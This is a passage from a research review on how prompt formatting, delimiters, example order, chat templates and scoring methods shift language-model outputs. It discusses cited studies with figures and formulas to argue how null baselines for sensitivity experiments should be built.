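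The question mark was also the worst delimiter for Gemma on all three benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65.0% with it and between 79.0% and 81.4% with the other delimiters. This may be because the delimiter comes straight after the answer to an example, so "B" becomes "B?". A reader could take this as doubt about the answer, in which case the question mark might not belong in a set of meaning-preserving changes. Excluding it would lower Gemma's CommonsenseQA spread from 16.4 points to 2.4, so researchers have to decide whether to include it before they see the results.

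Naming the delimiter raised average accuracy for all three models on every benchmark, in one case from 29.9% to 57.8%, but the spread narrowed in only five of the nine comparisons and widened in the other four. It widened most for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose from 24.8% to 74.4% with the percent sign but only from 24.2% to 28.0% with the underscore.

Su and colleagues also tried to reduce the sensitivity by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B with randomly varied delimiters, and report no consistent benefit. But after ordinary fine-tuning, without the variation, the same model had an MMLU spread of only 1.2 points, so there was little to reduce. Without the spread before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the sensitivity or the model never had much. In either case, the result shows that small models don't always have large delimiter effects.

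### Proposed explanations

Su and colleagues suggest that a good delimiter directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt. They used a task in which the model has to return the value for one key from a list of keys and values in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. They then compared a line break with a space by feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and records how the output changes. The score for the correct key was 25% higher with the line break, a statistically significant difference. This fits their suggestion, but the evidence comes from two delimiters and one model, and it doesn't show why the line break has this effect. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since line breaks were by far the most common delimiter in a public instruction-tuning dataset that they examined. But familiarity doesn't easily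 explain why the exclamation mark, which people rarely use to separate examples, gave Qwen and Gemma their best MMLU scores.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account. A model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers representing the text so far. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\Delta h$ the difference between them. If the difference is small, the change in the log-probability of a token $y$ is approximately its gradient (how steeply it changes with the hidden state) multiplied by $\Delta h$:

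$$\log \pi(y\,|\,h_1) - \log \pi(y\,|\,h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y\,|\,h_0)^\top \Delta h$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the size of such a product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. Under the approximation, this gives an upper bound:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y\,|\,h)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y\,|\,h_0)\|\;\|\Delta h\|$$

Liu and Chu found that the internal distance between equivalent prompts, $\|\Delta h\|$, grew in Llama-3.2-3B from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If it had stayed small, the output could hardly have changed. They contrast this with an image classifier, which pulled pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. When they forced $\Delta h$ to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell.

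The account has some weaknesses. A high upper bound allows a large change in the output but doesn't cause one. The approximation holds only for small differences, but the main finding is that the differences become large. Liu and Chu also rescaled the image classifier's vectors to equal length before measuring distances, but used the raw differences for the language models. Hidden states often get longer in later layers, so some of the growth in the differences may come from length rather than direction. And under almost any theory, making two internal states identical should make the outputs more alike.

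FormatSpread gives some independent support for the link between internal distance and behaviour. The classifier that identified formats from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state also worked, though less reliably, with only the two most informative dimensions of that state. Sclar and colleagues found that tasks where this two-dimensional version was more accurate tended to have larger spreads. The correlation was 0.42 with one few-shot example and 0.56 with five.

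Liu and Chu found that typing errors moved the hidden state of Qwen1.5-4B furthest, followed by errors in spacing, casing and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. They attribute this to tokenization, since a typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. A baseline built from typing errors may therefore be higher than one built from paraphrases, even if a reader would consider both harmless.

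They also report that in nine of their eleven models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the correct answer's logit than the question did. But if a template adds the same amount to every logit, the softmax cancels it and the output probabilities stay the same. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the template's effect reaches those probabilities, or whether the template affects them more than the question does.

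A simpler explanation for part of the problem is that a format makes certain answers more likely regardless of the question. Batch calibration, one of the five remedies that Seleznyov and colleagues compared, corrects for exactly this. For a batch of $B$ questions in the same format $C$, it subtracts each label's average log-probability before choosing the answer:

$$\hat{y}^{(i)} = \arg\max_y \left[\log p(y\,|\,x^{(i)},C) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log p(y\,|\,x^{(j)},C)\right]$$

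If a format raises the log-probability of "A" by the same amount for every question, the subtraction in batch calibration removes the increase. The method significantly reduced the spread for six of eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so a general bias towards some labels probably accounts for part of the format effect. This bias may also explain the 4.3% score in the stereotype task. Batch calibration can hurt performance when one label really is more common, because it treats the label's true frequency as a bias. In a test where 90% of the items had the same correct label, it lost more than any other method.

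Fine-tuning on varied formats was much less effective. It raised accuracy but reduced the spread significantly for only one of the eight models. For all eight, accuracy varied more between formats when Seleznyov and colleagues scored generated text than when they ranked the options by probability. This is one reason some researchers regard much of the spread as an artifact of scoring.

### Newer and larger models

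Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two frontier models from early 2025, GPT-4.1 and the March version of DeepSeek V3, on ten of their 52 tasks to limit the cost. The figures are averages over those ten tasks, in accuracy points.

| Model | Standard deviation across formats | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

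The frontier models were much steadier, although their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Asking each question in several formats and taking the majority answer lowered the average spread further, to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1.

Seleznyov and colleagues take this as a sign that scale improves robustness, whereas Su and colleagues found no such improvement between two sizes of Llama. These findings are compatible because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 differ from the small models in training as well as size, so scale may not be the reason their answers vary less. The gap between GPT-4o's 45.6 points and GPT-4.1's 3.2 doesn't measure progress either, because the two studies used different tasks and edits, and one tried 30 delimiters while the other tried ten formats.

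An informal test of 14 models in 2026 varied more than layout. It used only seven prompts, about honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The testers ran each original prompt 20 times to estimate sampling noise, then tried 26 variations, with four responses to each. Some variations introduced typing errors or changed the formatting, but others changed the sentiment or added hypothetical framing, and a competent reader could reasonably say that these alter the request. On the sycophancy prompts, nearly all the models gave answers that differed more between variations than between repeats. Across all the prompts, the results were too noisy to show whether more capable models were more consistent.

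Very little is known about formatting sensitivity in the newest models. None of these results isolates the effect of layout on a frontier model from 2026, and the figures for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 cover only ten tasks with a fixed set of answers, so they don't extend to long responses or multi-step reasoning. The low spreads of 2025 may have continued, but researchers can't assume so and need to measure the baseline for the model and task they are studying.

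## How far example order and chat templates move a model's answers

Reordering few-shot examples leaves their wording unchanged, and example order was one of the first sources of prompt sensitivity that researchers measured. Chat templates are harder to classify because removing one may change the task as well as the format.

### Reordering the same examples

Zhao and colleagues reported in a 2021 paper on calibration that changing only the order of the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Lu and colleagues reported in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022) that, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, some orders came close to the best published results while others left the models near random guessing.

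Those figures describe extremes, which grow as a researcher tries more orders. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, used standard deviations instead, and asked whether the order of the examples matters as much as the choice of examples. For each task they drew ten sets of examples, arranged every set in ten random orders, and measured accuracy on the same 500 test questions. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy with example set $i$ in order $j$. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across the $P$ orders of one set, averaged over all $M$ sets:

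$$\sigma_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{std}(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,P})$$

Selection sensitivity reverses the roles. It is the standard deviation across the sets in one order, averaged over all orders:

$$\sigma_{\text{selection}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \text{std}(a_{1,j},\dots,a_{M,j})$$

The second formula makes sense only if "order $j$" means the same thing for every set of examples. Li and colleagues therefore sorted each set alphabetically, by label and then by text, and applied the same ten shuffles to every set.

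Across all models and datasets, the average was 1.97 accuracy points for example order and 2.25 for example selection, which is only 14% higher. The table gives some of the results by model.

| Model | Reordering the examples | Choosing other examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
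| DeepSeek Distill, 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Under the same normal approximation as for formats, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy differs by 1.3 points on average between two random example orders, and by more than 3.3 points in 5% of cases. A 2-point change in this model's accuracy after a targeted edit would therefore be within the range expected from reordering the examples alone.

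Li and colleagues see a slight tendency for larger models to be steadier. This holds within the Qwen family, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama was more sensitive to order than the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. GPT-5 Nano has the lowest ratio, and they describe it as the most order-sensitive model, but three of the open models varied more when their examples were reordered.

Selection sensitivity exceeded order sensitivity by only 9% in classification tasks, but by 46% in two mathematics tasks where the model writes out an answer, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

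Some of the order effect carries over to new questions. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on a separate set of questions and kept the best one. In classification, choosing among 16 to 32 orders this way reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best order on the test questions. But the best order for GSM8K did no better than an average order on MATH, and vice versa.

The sorting step suggests one reason an order might work well with several sets of examples. The classification prompts have twice as many examples as labels, presumably two for each label, so after sorting, a given shuffle puts the labels in the same sequence whatever the examples are. An order may do well because of that sequence, for example because the last two examples have different labels. A researcher who worries that the label sequence is itself a hint can keep it fixed and swap only examples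 that share a label.

### Why order makes a convenient null

Reordering avoids most of the arguments about whether a rewording preserves meaning. The reordered prompt contains the same examples, the same words and almost exactly the same tokens, so nobody has to judge whether "fairly" means the same as "somewhat". There are also plenty of variants. A prompt with $n$ examples has

$$n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$$

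orders, which is 40,320 for eight examples. A program can draw a random sample from them without another model's help. With two examples for each of four labels, even the stricter version that keeps the label sequence fixed allows 16 orders.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, express the ideal as an equation. If $q_\pi$ is the prompt with its parts in order $\pi$, and $y$ is a response, then for any two orders

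$$P(y\,|\,q_\pi) = P(y\,|\,q_{\pi'})$$

A model whose answers did not depend on example order would have an order baseline of zero. Ordinary language models can't be expected to meet this condition, because their calculations include each token's position and they process each token using only that token and the ones before it. The model therefore processes the first example without information from the others, and the last example with information from all of them. Swapping the two changes the internal state from which the model computes its answer.

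An order effect can easily be mistaken for an effect of a concept. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini about a son who builds a Lego castle and a daughter who designs a Lego garden, then asked which child was smarter. The model chose whichever child was listed as the first option. Someone who saw only one of the two responses might have taken it as a sign of gender bias. Guan and colleagues collected a single response for each order, so sampling noise could also explain the change. In a larger test, the model had to choose the better of two answers to each of 1,958 questions. Swapping the order of the answers lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.56 to 0.51.

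An order baseline requires a prompt with several interchangeable parts, which a single patient description doesn't have. Because reordering doesn't change the wording, this baseline may also be lower than one made from paraphrases, particularly for a model whose training included shuffled prompts. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions from retrieved documents, then compared it with a version trained on every item in eight orders. They measured consistency as the share of answers across eight orders that matched the most common answer. Shuffled training raised consistency from 81.2% to 86.5% but lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 56.3%. Such training lowers the order baseline, but it doesn't necessarily make answers more stable when the wording changes, and the answers that stay the same may be wrong.

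### Order effects in models from 2026

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that accept both text and images, including six closed models that were available in May 2026. They shuffled answer options, passages of evidence, retrieved documents, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. Each item appeared in six orders, and it counted as flipped if the six answers weren't all the same:

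$$\text{flip}_i = \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,6}\}| > 1\,\big]$$

This measure is stricter than the flip rate between two versions of a prompt. If one answer out of six differs from the rest, the whole item counts as flipped, although only 5 of the 15 pairs disagree. As with the spread, adding more orders can raise the figure but not lower it.

Averaged over the five kinds of shuffling, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest flip rate, at 13.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5 followed at 17% and 19%, while the twelve open models ranged from 31% to 62%. More capable models flipped less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95, although Paruchuri and colleagues estimated capability from the same answers they used to count flips.

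These figures include sampling noise. To estimate it, Paruchuri and colleagues gave two Gemini models the same order six times and subtracted the resulting flip rate from the one for six different orders:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{FlipRate}_{\text{permuted}} - \text{FlipRate}_{\text{same}}$$

Both rates use six answers per item, so the comparison is fair. The table shows the results on two medical benchmarks at temperature zero.

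| What changes order | Model | Same order six times | Six orders | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 |
| Images | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 |
| Passages of evidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 |
| Passages of evidence | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 |

Order has an effect beyond sampling noise in all four rows, but the noise is considerable. Flash gave at least two different answers to 15% of the evidence questions with an unchanged prompt, even at temperature zero. When Paruchuri and colleagues shuffled the answer options of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, order accounted for about 51% to 75% of the flip rate. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the evidence benchmark has only 150 questions.

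The excess shrinks at higher temperatures. For shuffled options, it fell from 5.2 points to 1.7 for Pro and from 4.9 to 2.2 for Flash. This doesn't necessarily mean that order matters less, because random sampling already flips the answers to many questions on which the model is undecided, leaving fewer for a new order to flip. Paruchuri and colleagues also measured the swing in accuracy between orders, corrected for this noise. It fell much less, from 13.4 points to 10.2 for Pro.

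The Gemini figures can't be used for the other models. In a separate check with three repeated calls, the answers disagreed 6.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 28.7% for ChatGPT 5.5. Taking a majority vote over the repeats changed the flip rates between orders by no more than 4 points, which suggests that noise doesn't cause most of the flips. But without a full same-order control, we can't tell how much of ChatGPT 5.5's 19% flip rate comes from order.

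The reasoning limit can also affect the baseline. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000 lowered its flip rate on the evidence questions from 41% to 28% but made no difference on MMLU-Pro. A researcher who uses different limits for the targeted edit and the baseline could mistake the effect of the limit for an effect of the concept.

Paruchuri and colleagues ran a smaller test of few-shot order with the two Gemini models. Reordering the examples flipped between 0% and 0.5% of the items on GSM8K, but 32% to 54% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They suggest the difference arises because a word problem has one correct answer, whereas many different programs can solve the same coding task. Since the order baseline can vary this much between tasks for the same model, researchers can't carry it over from one task to another.

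Reordering changes a prompt's meaning when the text refers to the order. In one image benchmark in the study, 52 of the 70 items referred to an image by its position, as in a question about the second picture, so shuffling the images changed which image the question was about. Paruchuri and colleagues removed these items from their main results. Few-shot prompts need the same check, because an instruction may mention "the last example" or say that the examples get harder.

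### What a chat template adds

A chat template turns a whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens. For the instruction "Write a metaphor about time.", a template in the style of Llama 3 produces this one:

| What the model receives, in order | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A special token | Marks the start of the text |
| The word "user" between two special tokens | Names the writer of the next message |
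| Write a metaphor about time. | The message |
| A special token | Marks the end of the message |
| The word "assistant" between two special tokens | Signals that a reply comes next |

The model then continues the sequence, and the software shows the continuation as the reply. Many templates also insert a system message with general instructions before the user's first message.

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, treats this markup as an unusual string. The markup gets its function in post-training, when developers train the model on many conversations that all use it. The model learns that the text after the assistant's header should be a helpful reply.

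### Removing the template

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, studied how the template affects the variety of a model's responses. They compared four versions of the same prompt: a full template with all the usual markup, a fake template that kept the layout but replaced the special tokens with meaningless strings, a minimal version that replaced the special tokens with the plain words "user" and "assistant", and the bare instruction.

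For the tasks with commonsense questions and story openings, they generated ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0. They converted every response into a vector $\mathbf{e}$ that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between pairs of responses:

$$D = \text{avg}_{i<j}\,\big(1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\big)$$

When Llama-3-8B continued short everyday stories, $D$ was 0.19 with the full template and 0.38 with the bare instruction. Across five models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more varied output than the full template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For invented news items, the template produced mostly science stories, while the bare instruction also produced sport, health and politics.

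Of the two intermediate versions, the one that replaced the special tokens with meaningless strings increased diversity only modestly. The minimal version increased it more, but its outputs were still much less diverse than those from the bare instruction. The special tokens are therefore not the only cause, and text that merely looks like a conversation brings out much of the trained behaviour.

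Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the template's function comes from training. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a large set of instructions with the template, then tested that model with and without it. They also fine-tuned a second version on the same instructions without a template. The figures are percentages on four benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

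| Benchmark | Template in training and testing | Template in training only | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.7 | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.4 | 23.9 | 43.6 |
| IFEval | 30.9 | 16.5 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval | 16.5 | 30.5 | 12.8 |

The first two columns come from the same model, and removing the template lowered its GSM8K score by 15 points and its IFEval score by nearly half. The model in the third column was fine-tuned without a template and did at least as well on both benchmarks without one. So omitting the template lowers scores only for a model that was fine-tuned with it.

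Results on the other two benchmarks show that the template's effect on one task may not generalize to others. Removing the template changed the MMLU score by only 0.1 points but nearly doubled the HumanEval score. A HumanEval prompt is the beginning of a program, and the task is to continue it.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) also shows that difference between continuing and replying. Kwon and Zou gave models vague openings such as "Let's think step by step." With a template, the models often asked what the user wanted to think through. Without one, they continued the text as if it came from a document, producing programming problems, fiction, religious writing and exam questions. Between 1.9% and 10.3% of the outputs, depending on the model family, got stuck repeating a phrase.

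Kwon and Zou also asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most responses described time as a river or a weaver when the prompt used the chat template, but without it, responses also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. This comparison uses one prompt and a plot of the responses, and doesn't measure divergence. Some of the added variety may also come from text that doesn't answer the request, since a model that continues a document may be less likely to stop after one metaphor.

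### How a template changes what a model says about itself

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) provides the most direct warning for research on beliefs. Maczan asked eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, ten questions about themselves, such as what it feels like to be them. He generated ten responses to each question, and another model recorded whether each response contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") or claimed some kind of experience ("I feel").

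| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no template | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, no template | 36% | 15% |
| Instruction-tuned, with template | 53% | 1% |

Adding the template raised the rate of disclaimers and lowered the rate of claimed experience in all eight instruction-tuned models. Post-training alone raised the rate of disclaimers by 24 points, and the template added another 17. The template almost eliminated claims of experience. Maczan calls the template a switch, which is a little strong for disclaimers, since they were already common without it, but fits claims of experience better.

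Maczan also looked for the effect inside three of the models. For each, he subtracted the average internal state during responses without disclaimers from the average during responses with them. When he added the resulting vector to the model's internal state as it wrote, with no template in the prompt, the model gave disclaimers at least as often as it usually did with a template. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 33% to 53%, compared with 52% with the template. A random vector of the same length had little effect in two of the models but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 percentage points, so the evidence from Qwen is weaker. The experiment shows that the vector can reproduce the template's effect on disclaimers, but not that the template works through the same vector.

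One limitation is that Maczan didn't run the base models with a template. If post-training gives the markup its function, adding the template to a base model should change these rates much less. Fine-tuning results from Yun and colleagues suggest the same, but they concern benchmark scores rather than these rates.

Suppose a researcher tests whether telling a model that it is about to be shut down changes how it describes itself. With the chat template on, this edit to the prompt raises disclaimers by 10 points. If the null baseline includes prompts without a template, it contains shifts of about 17 points unrelated to rewording, and the edit's effect looks negligible. If the baseline contains only rewordings inside the template, a typical shift might be 3 points, and the same effect looks substantial.

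### Which template changes belong in a null baseline

A null baseline should vary the form of a request without changing the task, so it shouldn't include removing the chat template from an instruction-tuned model's prompt. Such a model has learned in training to use the template's markup to determine whether to reply to a message or continue a document. Removing the markup therefore changes the task for the model, even though a person would understand "Write a metaphor about time." the same way with or without it.

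Ordinary layout may also hint at where a text comes from, but the developer put the same chat template markup around every training conversation so that the model would respond to it.

As a workable rule, the difference between two versions of a prompt is a candidate for the null baseline if the developer's own formatting code could have produced both from the same conversation, with the same messages in the same roles. Otherwise, at least one version is in a format that may never have appeared in the model's post-training.

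| Change | In the null? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the template | No | The model may continue the text instead of replying |
| Replacing special tokens with other strings | No | The markers that the model learned are gone |
| Keeping only the words "user" and "assistant" | No | The result resembles a conversation but not the trained format |
| Using another model's template | No | The model may not have learned that markup |
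| Moving an instruction from the user's message to the system message | No | Developers can train models to treat the roles differently |
| Presenting few-shot examples as earlier turns of the conversation | No | The examples become answers that the model appears to have given |
| Optional spacing that the official template allows | Yes | Both versions are valid |
| Changing layout or wording inside a message | Yes, if the meaning stays the same | The template itself hasn't changed |

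Data from Yun and colleagues give some support to the case against switching between complete templates. They tested a condition that picks one of several chat templates at random. On most measures, its outputs were about as varied as those with the single standard template, but its IFEval score was 53.4%, compared with 30.9% for the standard template. They describe the mixing as happening during generation. If that is the only difference, the choice of template greatly affects how well the model follows instructions, even when it barely affects variety. If the training also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the template.

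There is much less evidence on the effects of the changes in the "yes" rows. These three studies test large changes, such as a full template versus none, and not small ones, such as an extra line break after a header. Small variations within a valid template are plausible members of the null because they leave every role and marker in place. Their effect on the output has to be measured, and it may be surprisingly large for some models. That would be a reason to keep them in, since the baseline is meant to record such effects.

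When the template is under study, as in Maczan's experiment, removing it is the targeted edit, and the appropriate baseline is a set of rewordings with the template on. The argument from post-training doesn't apply to base models, since plain text is their natural format.

Researchers who want to study the model itself, apart from how a company deploys it, can run the comparison twice, once with the chat template and once without. Each run needs its own targeted edit and rewordings, because the baseline may differ between the two conditions and some effects may be visible in only one. For example, the rate of experience claims is 1% with the template, so an edit that reduces them could lower the rate by at most one percentage point.

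## Accuracy, answer flips and probability shifts as measures of sensitivity

Most studies of prompt sensitivity report accuracy, the share of a model's answers that match a reference. Accuracy compares each answer with the reference, not with the answer to another version of the prompt, so it isn't a divergence. It can stay the same while the model's probabilities change, and it can drop sharply because the scoring software fails to recognize correct answers.

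### What accuracy can hide

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and a new format makes it lose ten correct answers and gain ten others. Accuracy stays the same, but at least 20% of the answers have flipped. If $A(p)$ is the accuracy with prompt format $p$ and $F$ is the flip rate between two formats, then

$$|A(p) - A(p')| \le F$$

A 5-point change in accuracy therefore means that at least 5% of the answers flipped, but a stable accuracy doesn't mean that few did.

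Some studies make accuracy an even coarser measure by adding a threshold. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) records a "collapse point" when accuracy drops below 80% of its original level. None of its four models, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached that point in the tests of semantic variation. But a model that starts at 90% accuracy could fall to 72% without reaching it.

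### The dispute over scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The models were four open ones from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The open models were scored in two ways on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Log-likelihood scoring, like FormatSpread's probability ranking, takes the most probable option as the model's answer. In the other method, the model writes a full response, and a judge model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) checks whether it matches the reference answer. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

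Random guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25, and the templates may explain how a capable model could score that low. Five of the 12 ask for the answer in a set phrase, such as "The answer is [choice]." The most natural next token is then "The", so the probabilities of the letters at that position may have little to do with the answer the model would give. Four other templates number the options instead of using letters. Hua and colleagues don't report results for each template, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the earlier evidence that first-token probabilities can be misleading.

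They also calculated the rank correlation between each pair of templates, which measures how similarly the two ranked the models. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers it to 0.8. The table compares the two scoring methods on the same models and adds a check in which people marked the answers of one model per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, automatic scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same correctness in all 12 templates |
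|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The automatic scoring for MATH used a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. The instability therefore comes from poor scoring rules, not from automatic scoring in general. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge, so they don't depend on one particular judge.

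For the human check, three students marked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Over the six benchmarks, 73% of the questions had perfect agreement, meaning that the model was right under every template or wrong under every template. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is too strong, since on 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the model was right, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%. (The MATH templates also used different few-shot examples, so wording alone may not explain the changes there.)

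The ARC-Challenge check used Gemma-2, whose judged accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.005. Its correctness still changed at least once on 14% of the sampled questions, so gains and losses must have largely cancelled out.

The artifact also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, where using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.018. This casts some doubt on FormatSpread's figures for the same family, but FormatSpread's prompts contained solved examples that showed the model the expected answer format, so the correction may be smaller there.

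Some collapses in accuracy are real failures rather than scoring artifacts. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) counts malformed responses separately from wrong ones as it adds examples to the prompt. Qwen2-VL-2B lost half its accuracy without producing a single malformed response, so a better parser could not have restored its score. Two smaller models, by contrast, produced 90% to 98% malformed responses by the time their accuracy collapsed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Gemini Flash's instruction-following score fell by 10.7 points when a prompt with 80 instructions was laid out as prose and by 15.0 points when it was laid out as a table. Every other model stayed within about 2.5 points. On inspection, many of the affected responses contained a fragment of the model's own rule-checking in place of the essay, which any reader would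 mark as a failure.

### When the form of the answer changes

Rewording a prompt can lead a model to answer in a sentence instead of a single letter. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, call this output-mode collapse. They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts and gave them to five compact models from 2025 at temperature zero. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or option, only about 22% of the responses to the variants contained the correct label. They report that the other 78% were outside the set of allowed answers, and that the type of task predicted the collapse better than the model did.

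These figures add up to 100% without a category for responses that name a wrong option, so some of the 78% may be ordinary mistakes. If any of the variants dropped the request for a bare label, a conversational reply would also be reasonable, and that variant wouldn't belong in a null baseline.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, avoid the second problem by stating every output requirement in each version of the prompt. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the label, a supporting quotation and three key terms in JSON. They compared an original prompt with three paraphrases, running each version three times at temperature 0.2. When a response wasn't valid JSON, they still looked for a category label in the text.

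The table compares the original with the first paraphrase, and then gives the results of repeating the original.

| Model | Same label after paraphrase | Valid JSON in both | Same label in three repeats | Valid JSON in three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 31.1% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% | 14.6% | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.4% | 18.0% | 34.0% | 34.7% |

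Qwen's category nearly always stayed the same after the paraphrase, but its output was usually no longer valid JSON. In one response it correctly labelled an item about golf as "Sports" but left out the brackets around the list of key terms, which made the JSON invalid. Olmo often failed to give the same readable label even when the prompt was unchanged, so sampling noise explains a good deal of its low agreement after the paraphrase.

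A researcher's conclusions from such responses can depend on the parser. A program that accepts only valid JSON could read 98.6% of Qwen's responses to the original prompt but 31.2% after the first paraphrase. If it marked the rest as wrong, accuracy could appear to fall by up to 67 percentage points even though the chosen category hardly changed. Of Falcon3-7B's responses to the original prompt, 96.8% contained valid JSON, but none met the prompt's requirement to return JSON alone.

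Asking a model to reply in JSON can change its answers. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 prompts with many acceptable answers, with and without a request for JSON. For "Pick a word.", requesting JSON raised the share of models giving the most common answer from 41% to 64%. The most common answer stayed the same for 28 of the 31 prompts, so checking only the top answer would have missed most of the change. But only six models changed significantly when tested individually, so the effect is clearer for the group than for any one model. A study that asks for JSON should ask for it in every version of the prompt, including the baseline.

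### Using the same measure for the claim and the baseline

Better scoring lowers the baseline for judged correctness but not for option probabilities, which change by the same amount however the written answer is judged. A study that measures Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between option probabilities therefore has to compare the effect of its targeted edit with the full shift caused by format changes.

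Suppose a gender swap changes Gemma-2's accuracy by 3 points under log-likelihood scoring. That is negligible compared with the standard deviation of 28 points for the same scoring method. It would look large next to the judge's standard deviation of 0.5 points, but that comparison mixes two different measures. Even the 28-point baseline is probably too high for most experiments, because its templates request answers in different forms. A researcher can legitimately lower it by keeping the answer instruction fixed and varying the rest of the prompt.

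The baseline should use the same measure as the claim it tests. For a claim that gender changes the diagnosis a patient receives, the baseline is the rate at which judged diagnoses change after a paraphrase. For a claim that gender shifts the model's probabilities, it is the same divergence measured after a paraphrase, over the same options and with the same rescaling. One measure can't substitute for the other, because probabilities can shift without changing the answer users receive, which allows a low flip rate alongside a high JSD.

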